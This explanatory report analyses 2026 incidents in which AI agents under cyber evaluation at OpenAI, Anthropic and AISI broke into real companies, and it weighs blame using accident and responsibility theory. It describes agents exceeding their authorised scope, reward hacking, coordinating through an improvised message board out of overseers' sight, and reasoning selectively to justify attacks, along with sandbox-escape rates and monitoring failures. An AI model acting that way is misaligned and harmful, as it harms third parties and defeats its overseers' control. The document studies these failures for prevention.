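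Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as before. They included reinforcement-learning runs (training by trial and error), many evaluations unrelated to hacking, and logs from agents working for other agents. Anthropic first looked for signs of an internet connection, such as public web addresses, so the search didn't rely on anyone's belief about which environments were sealed. This step flagged 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2%, for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

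The search is fairly good evidence that Anthropic has no other incident like these four in its records. It is weaker evidence about incidents that look different, because Anthropic already knew about the four it recovered. There could also be milder cases, and an AI reviewer can accept a model's mistaken account of what it is doing, as one of Anthropic's newer monitors did when tested on the Mythos 5 transcript.

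### AISI's quick halt

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious change the agent had proposed on GitHub. AISI then stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to its most capable models. It had ended every run and isolated the relevant machines within an hour of the alert.

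AISI did this before it knew how many runs were involved or whether anyone had been harmed. It spent the following days finding out, using automated scans and expert review of all 122 runs. At OpenAI in June, responders also found agents doing something they should not have been able to do, but let the run continue.

AISI had an advantage because OpenAI and Hugging Face had made their incident public a week earlier, which gave anyone investigating strange traffic from a cyber evaluation in late July good reason to suspect the agents. AISI was slower than the one-hour figure suggests, because the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. It also had some luck that the agent used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, since an ordinary connection to GitHub might have looked like the internet use that AISI had allowed.

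| Case (2026) | First event | First signal | Halt | When those affected were told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 26 May: agents reach the internet; 11 July: break-in at Hugging Face | Late May: a team sees the message board and forbidden internet access | 19 July | 20 July, after Hugging Face had found the attack itself |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | April | 21 July: OpenAI's disclosure prompts a search | None; the runs were already over | One organisation was still uncontacted at disclosure on 30 July; Anthropic has since notified all of them |
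| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August: staff gather transcripts for METR | None; the run was already over | After its discovery in August |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July: unusual traffic | 28 July, within about an hour | Before disclosure on 4 August, with GitHub's help |

### Why the warnings had so little effect

OpenAI had monitors that read its models' chains of thought, but it had used them mainly on agents that write code for its staff and did not run them on these evaluations. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test. The alerts that did come were about network traffic, a broken service and account requests, and it took an investigation to connect any of these with what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI says its current monitors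 would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face.

The early signs appeared in training runs. OpenAI says it was already monitoring many of its most advanced training runs, but it has not said whether those included the ones where the signs appeared. After the incident, it searched millions of past runs. It found that over the course of one training run that contributed to the model behind the attack, agents had increasingly shared data through channels they were not supposed to use. OpenAI could have found this earlier if it had looked.

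Alerts are hard to interpret even in a well-monitored cyber evaluation, because agents are supposed to scan networks and attack machines. A responder has to know which machines belong to the exercise. An outage is also ambiguous, since heavy traffic can crash a service without a break-in. In July, responders discovered the intrusion only because they examined the service's accounts while restoring it after the outage.

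At OpenAI, the leaders who decided to resume the evaluations did not know about the message board. Rebuilding the package service erased the board, but only as a side effect. If the leaders had known about it, they would have had reason to check whether agents could create another one. Agents did so a day after the evaluations resumed.

It also seems to have been unclear who could stop a run. OpenAI is now writing rules on this and on who can approve a restart. It has said on-call staff gave advice on 27 June, but not who made the final decision. 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, cites employees who said OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions. However, they could act only on warnings that reached them. AISI was in a simpler position because it ran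 both the test and the systems the agents used.

Most victims could not raise the alarm. None of the organisations in Anthropic's first three incidents had detected the activity, according to The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents*. Some outsiders noticed an attack but could not tell where it came from. PyPI's security systems removed Mythos 5's malicious package, but Anthropic learned of the package only when it searched its own records. The student who spotted the malware on GitHub during AISI's test could not have known that a government institute was running the agent.

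Hugging Face did better because it used a language model to sort through its security data and connect suspicious signals. Its investigation had also found the network name of OpenAI's package service, which helped confirm the link to OpenAI on 20 July. It is unclear when Hugging Face found that name or whether anyone there recognised it. If someone did recognise it before 20 July, a call to OpenAI could have stopped the agents sooner.

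### Does "normalisation of deviance" explain it?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), about the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, which was not supposed to happen. Engineers studied the damage, judged the risk acceptable and approved further flights. Each safe return made the damage seem more normal. Vaughan argued that the engineers followed NASA's procedures and did not knowingly break rules, but their standard of acceptable risk gradually shifted.

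Vaughan's idea of the normalisation of deviance requires people to notice something wrong and repeatedly decide that it is acceptable. Nobody at Anthropic noticed the intrusions, so the idea cannot explain why they continued. It also doesn't fit OpenAI's response on 5 July, when the company treated the compromise as a security incident and made repairs. The decision to resume fits better with another of Vaughan's ideas, structural secrecy, which means that the way an organisation divides up its work can keep information from the people who need it, even when nobody is hiding anything.

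The advice on 27 June comes closest to normalisation, because the on-call staff knew what the agents were doing and let them continue. But this was a single decision, and there is no evidence that the same people knew about the observations in May.

Normalisation may better explain how developers came to regard bad behaviour by models in general. OpenAI calls reward hacking a long-standing problem and says it has fixed the vast majority of cases it has observed. Anthropic had described milder forms of its models' recklessness in earlier system cards. These cases had usually done little harm, so developers could easily see them as familiar defects to correct over time. NASA had come to see the damaged seals similarly. AISI's decision to keep allowing internet access is a weaker example, because AISI has not reported that earlier models misused it. AISI is now checking past evaluations for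 similar behaviour, and the results could change that assessment.

The New York Times reported a more direct failure at OpenAI, in a passage reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). Months before the attack, two employees emailed top executives because they were worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no further security measures.

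If this is accurate, the executives heard an explicit warning and put the release schedule first. Vaughan rejected that kind of explanation for Challenger, but it may be right for OpenAI. Whether it is depends partly on what the executives thought the risks were. The newspaper describes the emails as being about measuring the models' abilities and keeping the models secure, so the executives may not have realised that poor monitoring could also put other companies at risk.

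## Was the cause the model or the test environment?

Faster monitoring could have cut the 2026 intrusions short, but slow monitoring does not explain why agents attacked real companies. Some think the test environment failed, some think the model misbehaved, and others think the attacks required both.

In July 2026 Anthropic mainly blamed the test environment, calling its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment (the harness is the software that runs a test and connects the model to its tools). The best evidence for this view is that an agent on a sealed machine cannot attack a company on the internet, whatever it is inclined to do. In the OpenAI case, Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, also criticized how the company ran its test. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports his view that OpenAI relied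 on a judgement of the model's intent made at the start of the test, and should have reassessed the risk whenever the agents gained new capabilities.

In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz places more of the blame on the model. He argues that better infrastructure will not be enough as models improve, and that developers must fix their training but do not know how. The best evidence for this view, described in his later post *What Happened*, is that OpenAI's agents built a message board and shared ways to cheat during training, when a cyber evaluation could not explain their behavior.

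OpenAI's explanation includes both the model and the test environment. OpenAI describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks, but its technical report attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long runs and messages from other agents. Anthropic has since changed its explanation to include both as well.

### Why Anthropic changed its mind

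In July, Anthropic argued in part that Claude had "arguably reasonably" taken real systems for simulated ones, because it had been told in the prompt that it had no internet access. The company was also somewhat reassured that its newest model, the internal research model, had stopped once it recognised a real company. But it conceded that the lengths Mythos 5 went to in publishing its malicious package fell short of ideal behaviour.

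By early September, Anthropic had withdrawn the main conclusion, conceding that it had relied too heavily on Claude's account of its beliefs. In its new assessment, the company found the two alignment problems it had outlined on 31 August, which it now called recklessness and biased reasoning. Biased reasoning meant that the models interpreted evidence selectively to justify what they were doing.

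Anthropic still calls a configuration error the proximate cause, and it believes the incidents would not have happened in properly isolated environments. It also found no sign that the models had goals beyond their tasks, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they did. But it now thinks the models should have behaved properly even when the isolation failed.

The research model's reassuring behaviour was also unreliable. Anthropic re-ran the model from the point where it had recognised the real company, for up to ten actions each time, and it backed off in only 5.5% of these re-runs. Anthropic points out that a model with a small chance of stopping at any point may still stop eventually, if each decision is fairly independent of the last. For example, a model with a 5.5% chance of stopping in each of ten independent stretches would have about a 43% chance of stopping overall. If the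 decisions are strongly correlated, the model might never stop.

Anthropic deserves some credit for giving up a flattering explanation of its own product, but it was still studying its own models. It also relied on AI graders to classify much of the output and could not check all their work by hand. It is more confident in comparisons between versions of an experiment than in any single percentage.

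### Changing the evidence in front of Mythos 5

Mythos 5 attacked real systems while asserting in its chain of thought that the internet it was using was simulated. If it really believed this, the false statement in the prompt would explain much of its behavior. Anthropic ran several experiments to find out whether it did.

Researchers showed the output of each tool call in the run, without the preceding context, to separate instances of Mythos 5. These instances judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. In the run itself, the model had clearly identified such evidence as real only three times, in about 1% of its actions. In 72% it described the output as part of the simulation, and in the other 27% it ignored the question of whether the system was real. Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the evidence but rarely did so during the task.

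The gap between 79% and 1% probably overstates the bias. The separate instances were asked a direct question, while the original model was busy with something else. They also lacked the context in which Anthropic had told the model it was offline. A careful person who trusted that statement might have taken some realistic outputs for good imitations. It is harder to excuse the model for never systematically testing its belief, even when its plan required it to look for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number.

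Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers soon after it committed to its plan, but in only around 15% by action 250 and near zero when it published the package. The evidence had not weakened. This suggests that the model's commitment to the plan influenced what it said about its surroundings, but its answers are an imperfect guide to what it believed. For instance, it acknowledged the possibility in 27% of answers, up from 13%, when the researchers described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read. The wording of a question could also change the answer.

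In the most informative experiment, researchers edited the transcript to make the surroundings look more real or more fake, then re-ran the model for five turns. They did this from action 58, when the model was still exploring, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to the package. From action 67, the model said its target might be real in about 11% of re-runs, rising to 88% when it saw evidence of a real system. But it took out-of-bounds actions in about 45% of re-runs from that point, whatever the evidence. From action 58, the rate of out-of-bounds actions stayed between roughly 74% and 89%.

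If the model had acted only because it thought the internet was fake, it should have attacked less often once it started to doubt this. It did not, which is good evidence against the July explanation. Its behaviour did change when the researchers added a line stating unambiguously that a host was live on the public internet and not a replica. It then never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of re-runs it looked for a simulated way to do so.

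These re-runs start partway through a transcript, so the model may continue a course of action partly because the transcript shows it has already started. The edited outputs may also differ from anything a real system would produce.

Anthropic tested the effect of this momentum by inserting a message saying that only systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of re-runs when the message was the last thing it had read, and in 40% when it had taken three turns since reading it. In July, Anthropic had thought that a clear scope in the original prompt would probably have kept Claude off the internet. The experiment makes this less certain, because Mythos 5 had taken about 1,400 actions since reading the prompt when it published the package. A clear scope might still have worked, though, because a model that reads the limits before it has a plan might choose a different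 plan.

Finally, Anthropic used interpretability tools, which are meant to translate a model's internal activity into words. Mythos 5 called its environment simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of them the tools picked up a signal that the environment was real. The model could have had doubts it did not express, or the signal could be an error, since these tools sometimes produce false output. Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive.

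### Permission and a way to give up

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It assumed that a real company with the right name, reachable from the exercise, must be part of the exercise. When researchers asked it during the attack whether the company was real, it said yes 89% of the time, but in 75% of answers it also said it was authorised to access the company's system.

Making the company look more real had little effect on whether Opus 4.7 acted against it. When a record showed that the business was years old, the model did so in 67% of re-runs, down from 69%. A banner saying that access was not permitted reduced the share to 23%, and most of the remaining actions only read information. An explicit prohibition in a message to the model reduced the share to zero.

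These results support the view that better instructions would have helped. But most websites don't carry a notice forbidding attacks, and Opus 4.7 questioned ownership or permission in only 1.5% of re-runs. When researchers asked who had authorised it, and whether that covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that it did not have permission, so it could have worked this out without being asked. Like the other re-runs, these started from an attack already in progress, so the percentages may not apply to a fresh run.

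The test created an obstacle for the internal research model. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, while the model was still working. The model then wrote roughly 50,000 tokens about whether the internet it had access to was real and reached the wrong conclusion. Anthropic re-ran this part with an added instruction that let the model end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model gave up every time within four turns of discovering that the target was gone. When re-runs started later, at the point where it had been debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of them.

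In its original run, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it another machine's network address. The model recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to abort, but a misconfiguration in Anthropic's harness stopped the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, and it also broke into a third party's machine and read someone's personal information. The environment had given it both an opportunity and a reason to leave the exercise, but being unable to quit did not require it to attack anyone.

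### Different models in the same exercise

Anthropic also built new simulated exercises to test models without starting from another model's actions. One was a capture-the-flag task modelled on its own incidents and AISI's, in which the only solution lay outside the stated scope. An automated auditor ran the scenario. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model took actions such as faking an identity, planting a malicious file, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system.

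Another exercise tested whether models would try to escape a sandbox during ordinary coding work. A third recreated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, and its exploits were made easy so that it would test a model's willingness to attack rather than its ability.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag task | Attempted sandbox escape in coding work | Attack on the simulated Hugging Face |
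|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 variant trained to reward hack | Not reported | Not reported | 38% |

The capture-the-flag results are the clearest evidence that the choice of model matters, because the rate ranged from 12% to 82% across models in the same scenario. The other columns show that the situation matters too, since Mythos 5 never attacked the simulated Hugging Face. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its production models across all these tests, but in its own figures Sonnet 4.6 tried to escape the sandbox more often.

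The percentages don't measure how often these models would attack someone in normal use, because the auditor tried to elicit bad behaviour and Anthropic doesn't know how often agents face an impossible task with unclear authorisation. The models also had some justification for their actions. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only when they said that the environment was simulated, which it was. Mythos 5 said the same in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but treated whoever it met there as bots or actors.

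A model that attacks only when it believes it is in a simulation may do no harm outside a test if it can tell a simulation from the real world, but Mythos 5 had already mistaken the real internet for a simulation.

### How training contributed

Anthropic could not find a single cause of the biased reasoning in Mythos 5's training, though one decision probably made the model worse. Milder forms of this reasoning appeared in a few per cent of training episodes, but they did not become more common as training went on, so training did not obviously reward them.

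Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained on tasks meant to teach it about boundaries, including some where a legitimate obstacle made success impossible and the model was rewarded only for accepting failure. Anthropic left these tasks out of the other version's training, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy. Employees found that version much more usable, and it did only slightly worse on alignment tests, so Anthropic chose it for release. The company now says removing the tasks was a mistake.

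Anthropic later took a copy of the model from midway through training and trained it with more tasks of this kind. The copy's mean score for biased reasoning was about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 (lower is better). The test used only 12 simulated scenarios, and another model did the grading. Even so, the result suggests that part of the model's apparent failing came from a choice its developer made.

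OpenAI found a more direct link between training and its incident. It reviewed the chains of thought from earlier training runs and found that cheating had increased over the runs that contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a weakness that gave it access to the original, copied the library and was rewarded. In another, an agent had to set the time on a social media post but had no tool to do this. It gave itself administrator rights on the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded. Rewarding these actions made the model more likely to try something similar later.

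OpenAI thinks the agents increasingly exchanged data through improvised channels because training with an approved collaboration tool had taught models that working together was useful. In the training run OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, and only the more serious cases became more common.

OpenAI's review shows that the behaviour increased with training, but it does not include a comparison with a model that never encountered the faulty tasks. Anthropic partly filled this gap by testing a variant of Opus 4.8 whose training encouraged reward hacking. The variant attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while the ordinary Opus 4.8 never did. Because this was a simplified test of another company's model, the result supports OpenAI's explanation but does not prove it.

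The problem at OpenAI may also go beyond one model. In an interview quoted by Zvi, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told the journalist Alex Heath that its unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI paused training of its upcoming Astra model for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold.

### What impossible tasks do and do not explain

The 22% of ExploitGym tasks that no model at OpenAI had solved made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) takes this as a sign that the agents were highly motivated to solve the hardest tasks. But many had already stopped trying to solve them and were only trying to pass.

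OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to use the board. The effects of difficulty and time are hard to separate, because an agent that can't solve its task keeps working and has longer to find the board. The unsolved tasks also can't be assumed to be the impossible ones. No model had solved 22% of the targets, but METR cites the benchmark authors' estimate that 30–40% cannot be exploited with the intended vulnerability. One possible explanation is that OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained a flag, so models could pass some of these tasks another way.

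Impossible tasks explain why agents looked for another way to pass, but not why they thought it acceptable to attack a company. Unlike Mythos 5, these agents did not claim that their victim was simulated. METR found no case of an agent concluding that hacking Hugging Face was part of the intended task. One wrote in its reasoning that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued, writing "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The impossible task and the other agents were part of its situation, but the agent used them to justify an attack it had recognised as out of scope.

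Some agents made better decisions in the same environment. One decided that uploading malicious datasets was wrong and did not join the attack. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher from a compromised system, and the agent that had proposed the email obeyed. But such restraint was rare. Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none tried. METR checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for whether agents understood that they were out of bounds, and it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search them. The check shows that some agents knew, but it can't be used to estimate how many.

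OpenAI's best evidence that the setup mattered comes from an experiment it ran after the incident. The company measured how often a model compromised out-of-scope systems during ExploitGym, first with the simple prompts it uses for research models and then with the system prompt and harness from its released products. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the product setup. If this result holds up, the same model can be far more or less dangerous depending on its instructions and the software around it.

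OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary. They changed the prompt and the harness together, so they don't show which made the difference. OpenAI also doesn't name the model it tested, and it had locked away the one that led the attack. Even a hundredfold reduction might not have been enough in July. Applied proportionally, it would have cut the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face to seven, and a single agent found the first way in.

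### Why there is no single answer

The Opus 4.7 incident is simple enough to show how the two causes combine. Suppose the test environment is either isolated or open, and an agent whose search leads outside the exercise either stops or continues.

| | Agent stops | Agent continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Environment isolated** | No intrusion | No intrusion, because the attempt fails |
| **Environment open** | No intrusion, though the connection may go unnoticed | Intrusion |

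The actual incident belongs in the bottom right cell. It required both an open connection and a model that did not stop. If Irregular's environment had been isolated, Opus 4.7 could not have reached the real company, however recklessly it acted. The company would also have been safe if Opus 4.7 had stopped, even with the connection open.

Fixing the connection would have prevented the whole intrusion, and so would better behaviour by the model. It therefore makes no sense to ask what share of the intrusion the model and the test environment each caused, because each share would be 100%.

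People can still have good reasons to single out one cause, depending on what they compare the incident with, but doing so doesn't settle who was to blame. An engineer might compare it with the same test in a sealed environment, in which case the open connection made the difference. Someone deciding whether to release the model might compare it with other agents that had the same access. AISI's test allows this comparison because most of its agents stayed in scope with the same open access.

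The table works less well for the OpenAI case because the two conditions were not independent. OpenAI's agents created the opening themselves by exploiting flaws in the package service. The same environment might have contained a less capable or less persistent agent, so whether it counted as isolated depended partly on the model inside it. The environment also affected the agents' behavior, because impossible tasks gave them a reason to keep looking for a way out.

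### An example with assumed numbers

Suppose an evaluator runs 10,000 tests, 2,000 of which have no solution within scope, and isolation fails in 1% of runs regardless of the task or model. About 20 runs will then combine an impossible task with an open connection. In Anthropic's rebuilt task, Mythos 5 attacked an outsider in 82% of runs and Mythos 5.1 did so in 33%. At those rates, the evaluator should expect about 16 intrusions with Mythos 5 and about seven with Mythos 5.1.

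| Isolation fails | Agent attacks if it can | Expected intrusions in 2,000 impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 16.4 |
| 1% | 33% | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 82% | 1.6 |
| 0.1% | 33% | 0.7 |
| 5% | 33% | 33 |

These numbers don't forecast how often real incidents will happen, because Anthropic's task was designed to provoke bad behaviour. Irregular reported incidents in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, far below the 16 in the first row. Real failures also cluster, because one open connection affects every run in the same environment.

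In this example, improving the isolation prevents more intrusions than switching to the better-behaved model, but only because the assumed improvement in isolation is tenfold, while the better-behaved model lowers the attack rate by a factor of about 2.5. Doing both brings the expected number of intrusions below one.

In the last row, isolation no longer fails equally often for every model. If the better-behaved model is also more capable and escapes isolation in 5% of runs, the evaluator should expect 33 intrusions, twice as many as with the more reckless model. A model can therefore become less willing to attack outsiders and still cause more intrusions, if its ability to break out improves faster than its behaviour.

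## Who is responsible when many people and a machine contribute?

When an intrusion required both a reckless model and an open connection, it is still unclear who should answer for it, because several people usually contributed to each. Philosophers were discussing two versions of this problem long before AI agents could break into companies. One arises when nobody can predict what a machine will do, and the other when so many people share in a decision that nobody seems to have made it.

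### Matthias's responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias starts from the ordinary view that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose. On this view, the manufacturer of most machines specifies how they will behave, and an operator who uses them as specified accepts responsibility for the results. For example, a man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is responsible.

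Learning machines break this rule because nobody can fully specify how they will behave. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, which causes an expensive missed meeting. The lift had changed its own settings while in use, so the manufacturer could not have predicted the failure. The argument can be put in three steps:

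1. A person is responsible for a machine's action only if they had enough knowledge of it and control over it.
2. For a growing class of actions by learning machines, nobody has enough of either.
3. Nobody is therefore responsible for those actions.

Matthias does not think society will give up such machines, so it has to deal with the gap.

Matthias was most concerned about machines that keep learning in use. A language model's weights normally stay fixed during a test, but its developer still has trouble predicting its next action because that action depends on everything earlier in the run.

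The weak point is the second step. Running an unpredictable machine is itself an action that people can foresee and control, and Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. In another footnote, Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge as useless for deciding responsibility because it can't guarantee that a particular lift won't fail. This seems wrong, since a company that runs enough tests can expect some to go wrong even if the rate is low, although it can't tell which ones.

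### Denying the gap, or dividing it

Daniel Tigard rejects Matthias's conclusion in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises his argument in two cases. If we can trace a machine's action to a human, that human is responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, and machines are not fit to be blamed, then nobody is a proper target of blame. There is still no gap, because the demand to hold someone responsible was a mistake.

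The second case will not satisfy everyone. If an agent deletes a company's data, the company may accept that nobody deserves blame and still want an explanation, compensation and some assurance that it won't happen again. Calling the demand for blame a mistake doesn't provide any of these.

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) separate these demands. They argue that Matthias described only one of four gaps, and that bureaucracies and companies can produce gaps even when no learning machine is involved.

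| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise in a cyber evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | An agent escapes through an unknown flaw despite every reasonable precaution |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain what happened and their own part in it | Engineers cannot say why their model kept attacking |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its decisions to citizens | A government institute cannot justify giving agents internet access |
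| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to meet it | Two companies each leave it to the other to check the network |

Closing one gap may leave the others open. For example, a company can explain an incident in detail without making anyone responsible for preventing the next one.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also criticise the philosophers Simpson and Müller, who compare AI with bridges. A bridge sometimes collapses although its builders took all reasonable precautions, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but its meaning for AI is still disputed. Their reply is strongest where the harm depends on something new, such as how to train a model to stop, and weaker where the failure was an unchecked network connection, which engineers have known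 how to test for decades.

### The problem of many hands

When enough people have worked on a machine, it can be unclear who is responsible for what it does, even if the machine is predictable. The political scientist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. Writing about governments, where many officials contribute to each decision, Thompson rejected the usual solutions of blaming the person at the top or the organisation as a whole. Thompson instead judged each official by whether they helped cause the outcome and whether they acted from ignorance or under compulsion.

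*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) examines common excuses, because these criteria would let almost everyone off if they were applied carelessly. One excuse is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If this works for one person, it works for each of the others, and nobody is responsible. Ignorance is no excuse if it was deliberate or negligent. Executives cannot plead ignorance of a subordinate's exact mistake if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, as they are when staff have strong incentives to finish quickly.

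Thompson's point about ignorance also answers much of Matthias's argument. A developer may not be able to predict which company an agent will attack, or how, but can still know that an agent told to break into systems may break into the wrong one.

Thompson accepts that blaming individuals has limits. After a disaster such as a large oil spill, the harm may seem far out of proportion to the individual mistakes, even taken together. Thompson proposes appointing particular people to oversee how the organisation works and change it when necessary. If they fail to do so, everyone will know whom to hold responsible.

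In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied to computing the problem of "many hands", the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people contribute. She and three co-authors returned to it in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper and colleagues, 2022). Different teams write different parts of a program, those parts depend on outside software, and all of it runs on hardware that can also fail. Machine learning adds people who choose the data, train the model and decide whether it is good enough. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless regard tracing a harm through this chain as a solvable technical problem.

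Nissenbaum described three other barriers to accountability. Developers can present their errors as inevitable "bugs". People can blame the computer, although it is no more a moral agent than a bullet is. And companies can own software while disclaiming liability for what it does.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

Sometimes the wrong person is blamed for a failure. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

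At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, a valve jammed open and the reactor lost cooling water. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, and managers had tolerated recurring blockages in the plant's pipes for weeks. Less than two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming it mainly on human error.

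Not every accident produces a crumple zone. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine to give patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the public learned of these accidents slowly, after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. A scapegoat is more likely to emerge soon after a highly publicised accident, when few facts are known.

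Nobody was operating the agents step by step in 2026, so the people closest to the failures were contractors and on-call staff. Other people had decided how many agents to launch and how little to monitor them, but OpenAI's on-call staff would be easy to blame because they advised against stopping a run in June. The risk of misplaced blame may grow as developers assign more people to watch agents, because someone who must watch thousands of them will look responsible for any failure they miss. Elish cites research showing that people pay less attention as automation increases and cope badly when they have to take over in an emergency.

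### How safety engineers explain accidents

Safety researchers mostly want to prevent the next accident, so they look beyond the last person who made a mistake. In *Human Error* (1990), the psychologist James Reason distinguished such mistakes from latent failures, which are weaknesses that managers and designers may have built into a system years earlier. He later compared a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up.

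The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published during an Anthropic test got through several such defences. The network was not sealed, nobody was monitoring the run, the model's training did not stop it, and the public registry accepted the package. These failures were partly connected, because Anthropic's mistaken belief that the test was offline weakened three of the defences. It made live monitoring seem less urgent and, because it was written into the prompt, gave the model a reason to treat the registry as fake.

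Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, offers a better explanation in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), which treats safety as a control problem. An accident happens when a system fails to keep its behaviour within safe limits, which can occur even if every component works as designed. Whoever controls a process needs an accurate picture of it and feedback that corrects any errors in that picture. Anthropic misunderstood its test environment, and because it was not watching the run, nothing corrected the mistake.

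The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on Three Mile Island, argues that some accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that a failure in one part spreads to others before anyone can intervene. The package incident does not fit well, because its cause was simple and there was plenty of time to intervene. OpenAI's case fits better, since many agents shared one service and spread quickly through Hugging Face's systems, although OpenAI still had weeks of warnings.

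If accidents are inevitable in certain kinds of systems, as Perrow's theory holds, people are still responsible for the earlier decision to build and run such a system. Whoever makes that decision has to justify it.

### Blameless review and its limits

Software companies often investigate failures through blameless reviews, or postmortems. The reviewers assume that people acted sensibly given what they knew at the time, and look for the conditions that made a mistake easy. The main argument for blameless reviews is that people who fear punishment hide their mistakes, so the organisation learns less. Punishing an engineer also doesn't change those conditions, so the next engineer can make the same mistake.

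One objection to reviews that avoid blame is that they can leave out the decisions people made. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) makes this criticism of the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001, which deliberately avoided blaming individuals. The commission's report listed general faults such as a "failure of imagination" and said that "information was not shared", without identifying who should have shared it. Thompson argues that this also weakened the commission's proposals for reform, because redesigning a job requires knowing what the person who held it decided and what else they could have done.

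Anthropic's July report, which the company said was consistent with a blameless culture, has a similar weakness. It attributes the open connection to a "misconfiguration" and a "misunderstanding", but does not explain who set up the network, what each company had told the other, or whose job it was to check. The report is still more useful than a general call for greater care, because it lists safeguards that both companies could have used.

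A company can protect its employees and still answer for its decisions. It can leave out an engineer's name but report that the team responsible for the network had no instructions to test it, if that is what happened. It can also explain who set the deadline and who decided that nobody needed to watch the runs. Anthropic later did something like this without naming anyone when it disclosed that it had removed certain tasks from Mythos 5's training, explained why, and called the decision a mistake.

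### Who could have prevented the malicious package?

The package incident is a good test for these theories because a developer, a contractor, a public registry and a model all contributed to it. Applying Thompson's criteria would mean asking what each of them, and the engineers involved, could have foreseen and controlled.

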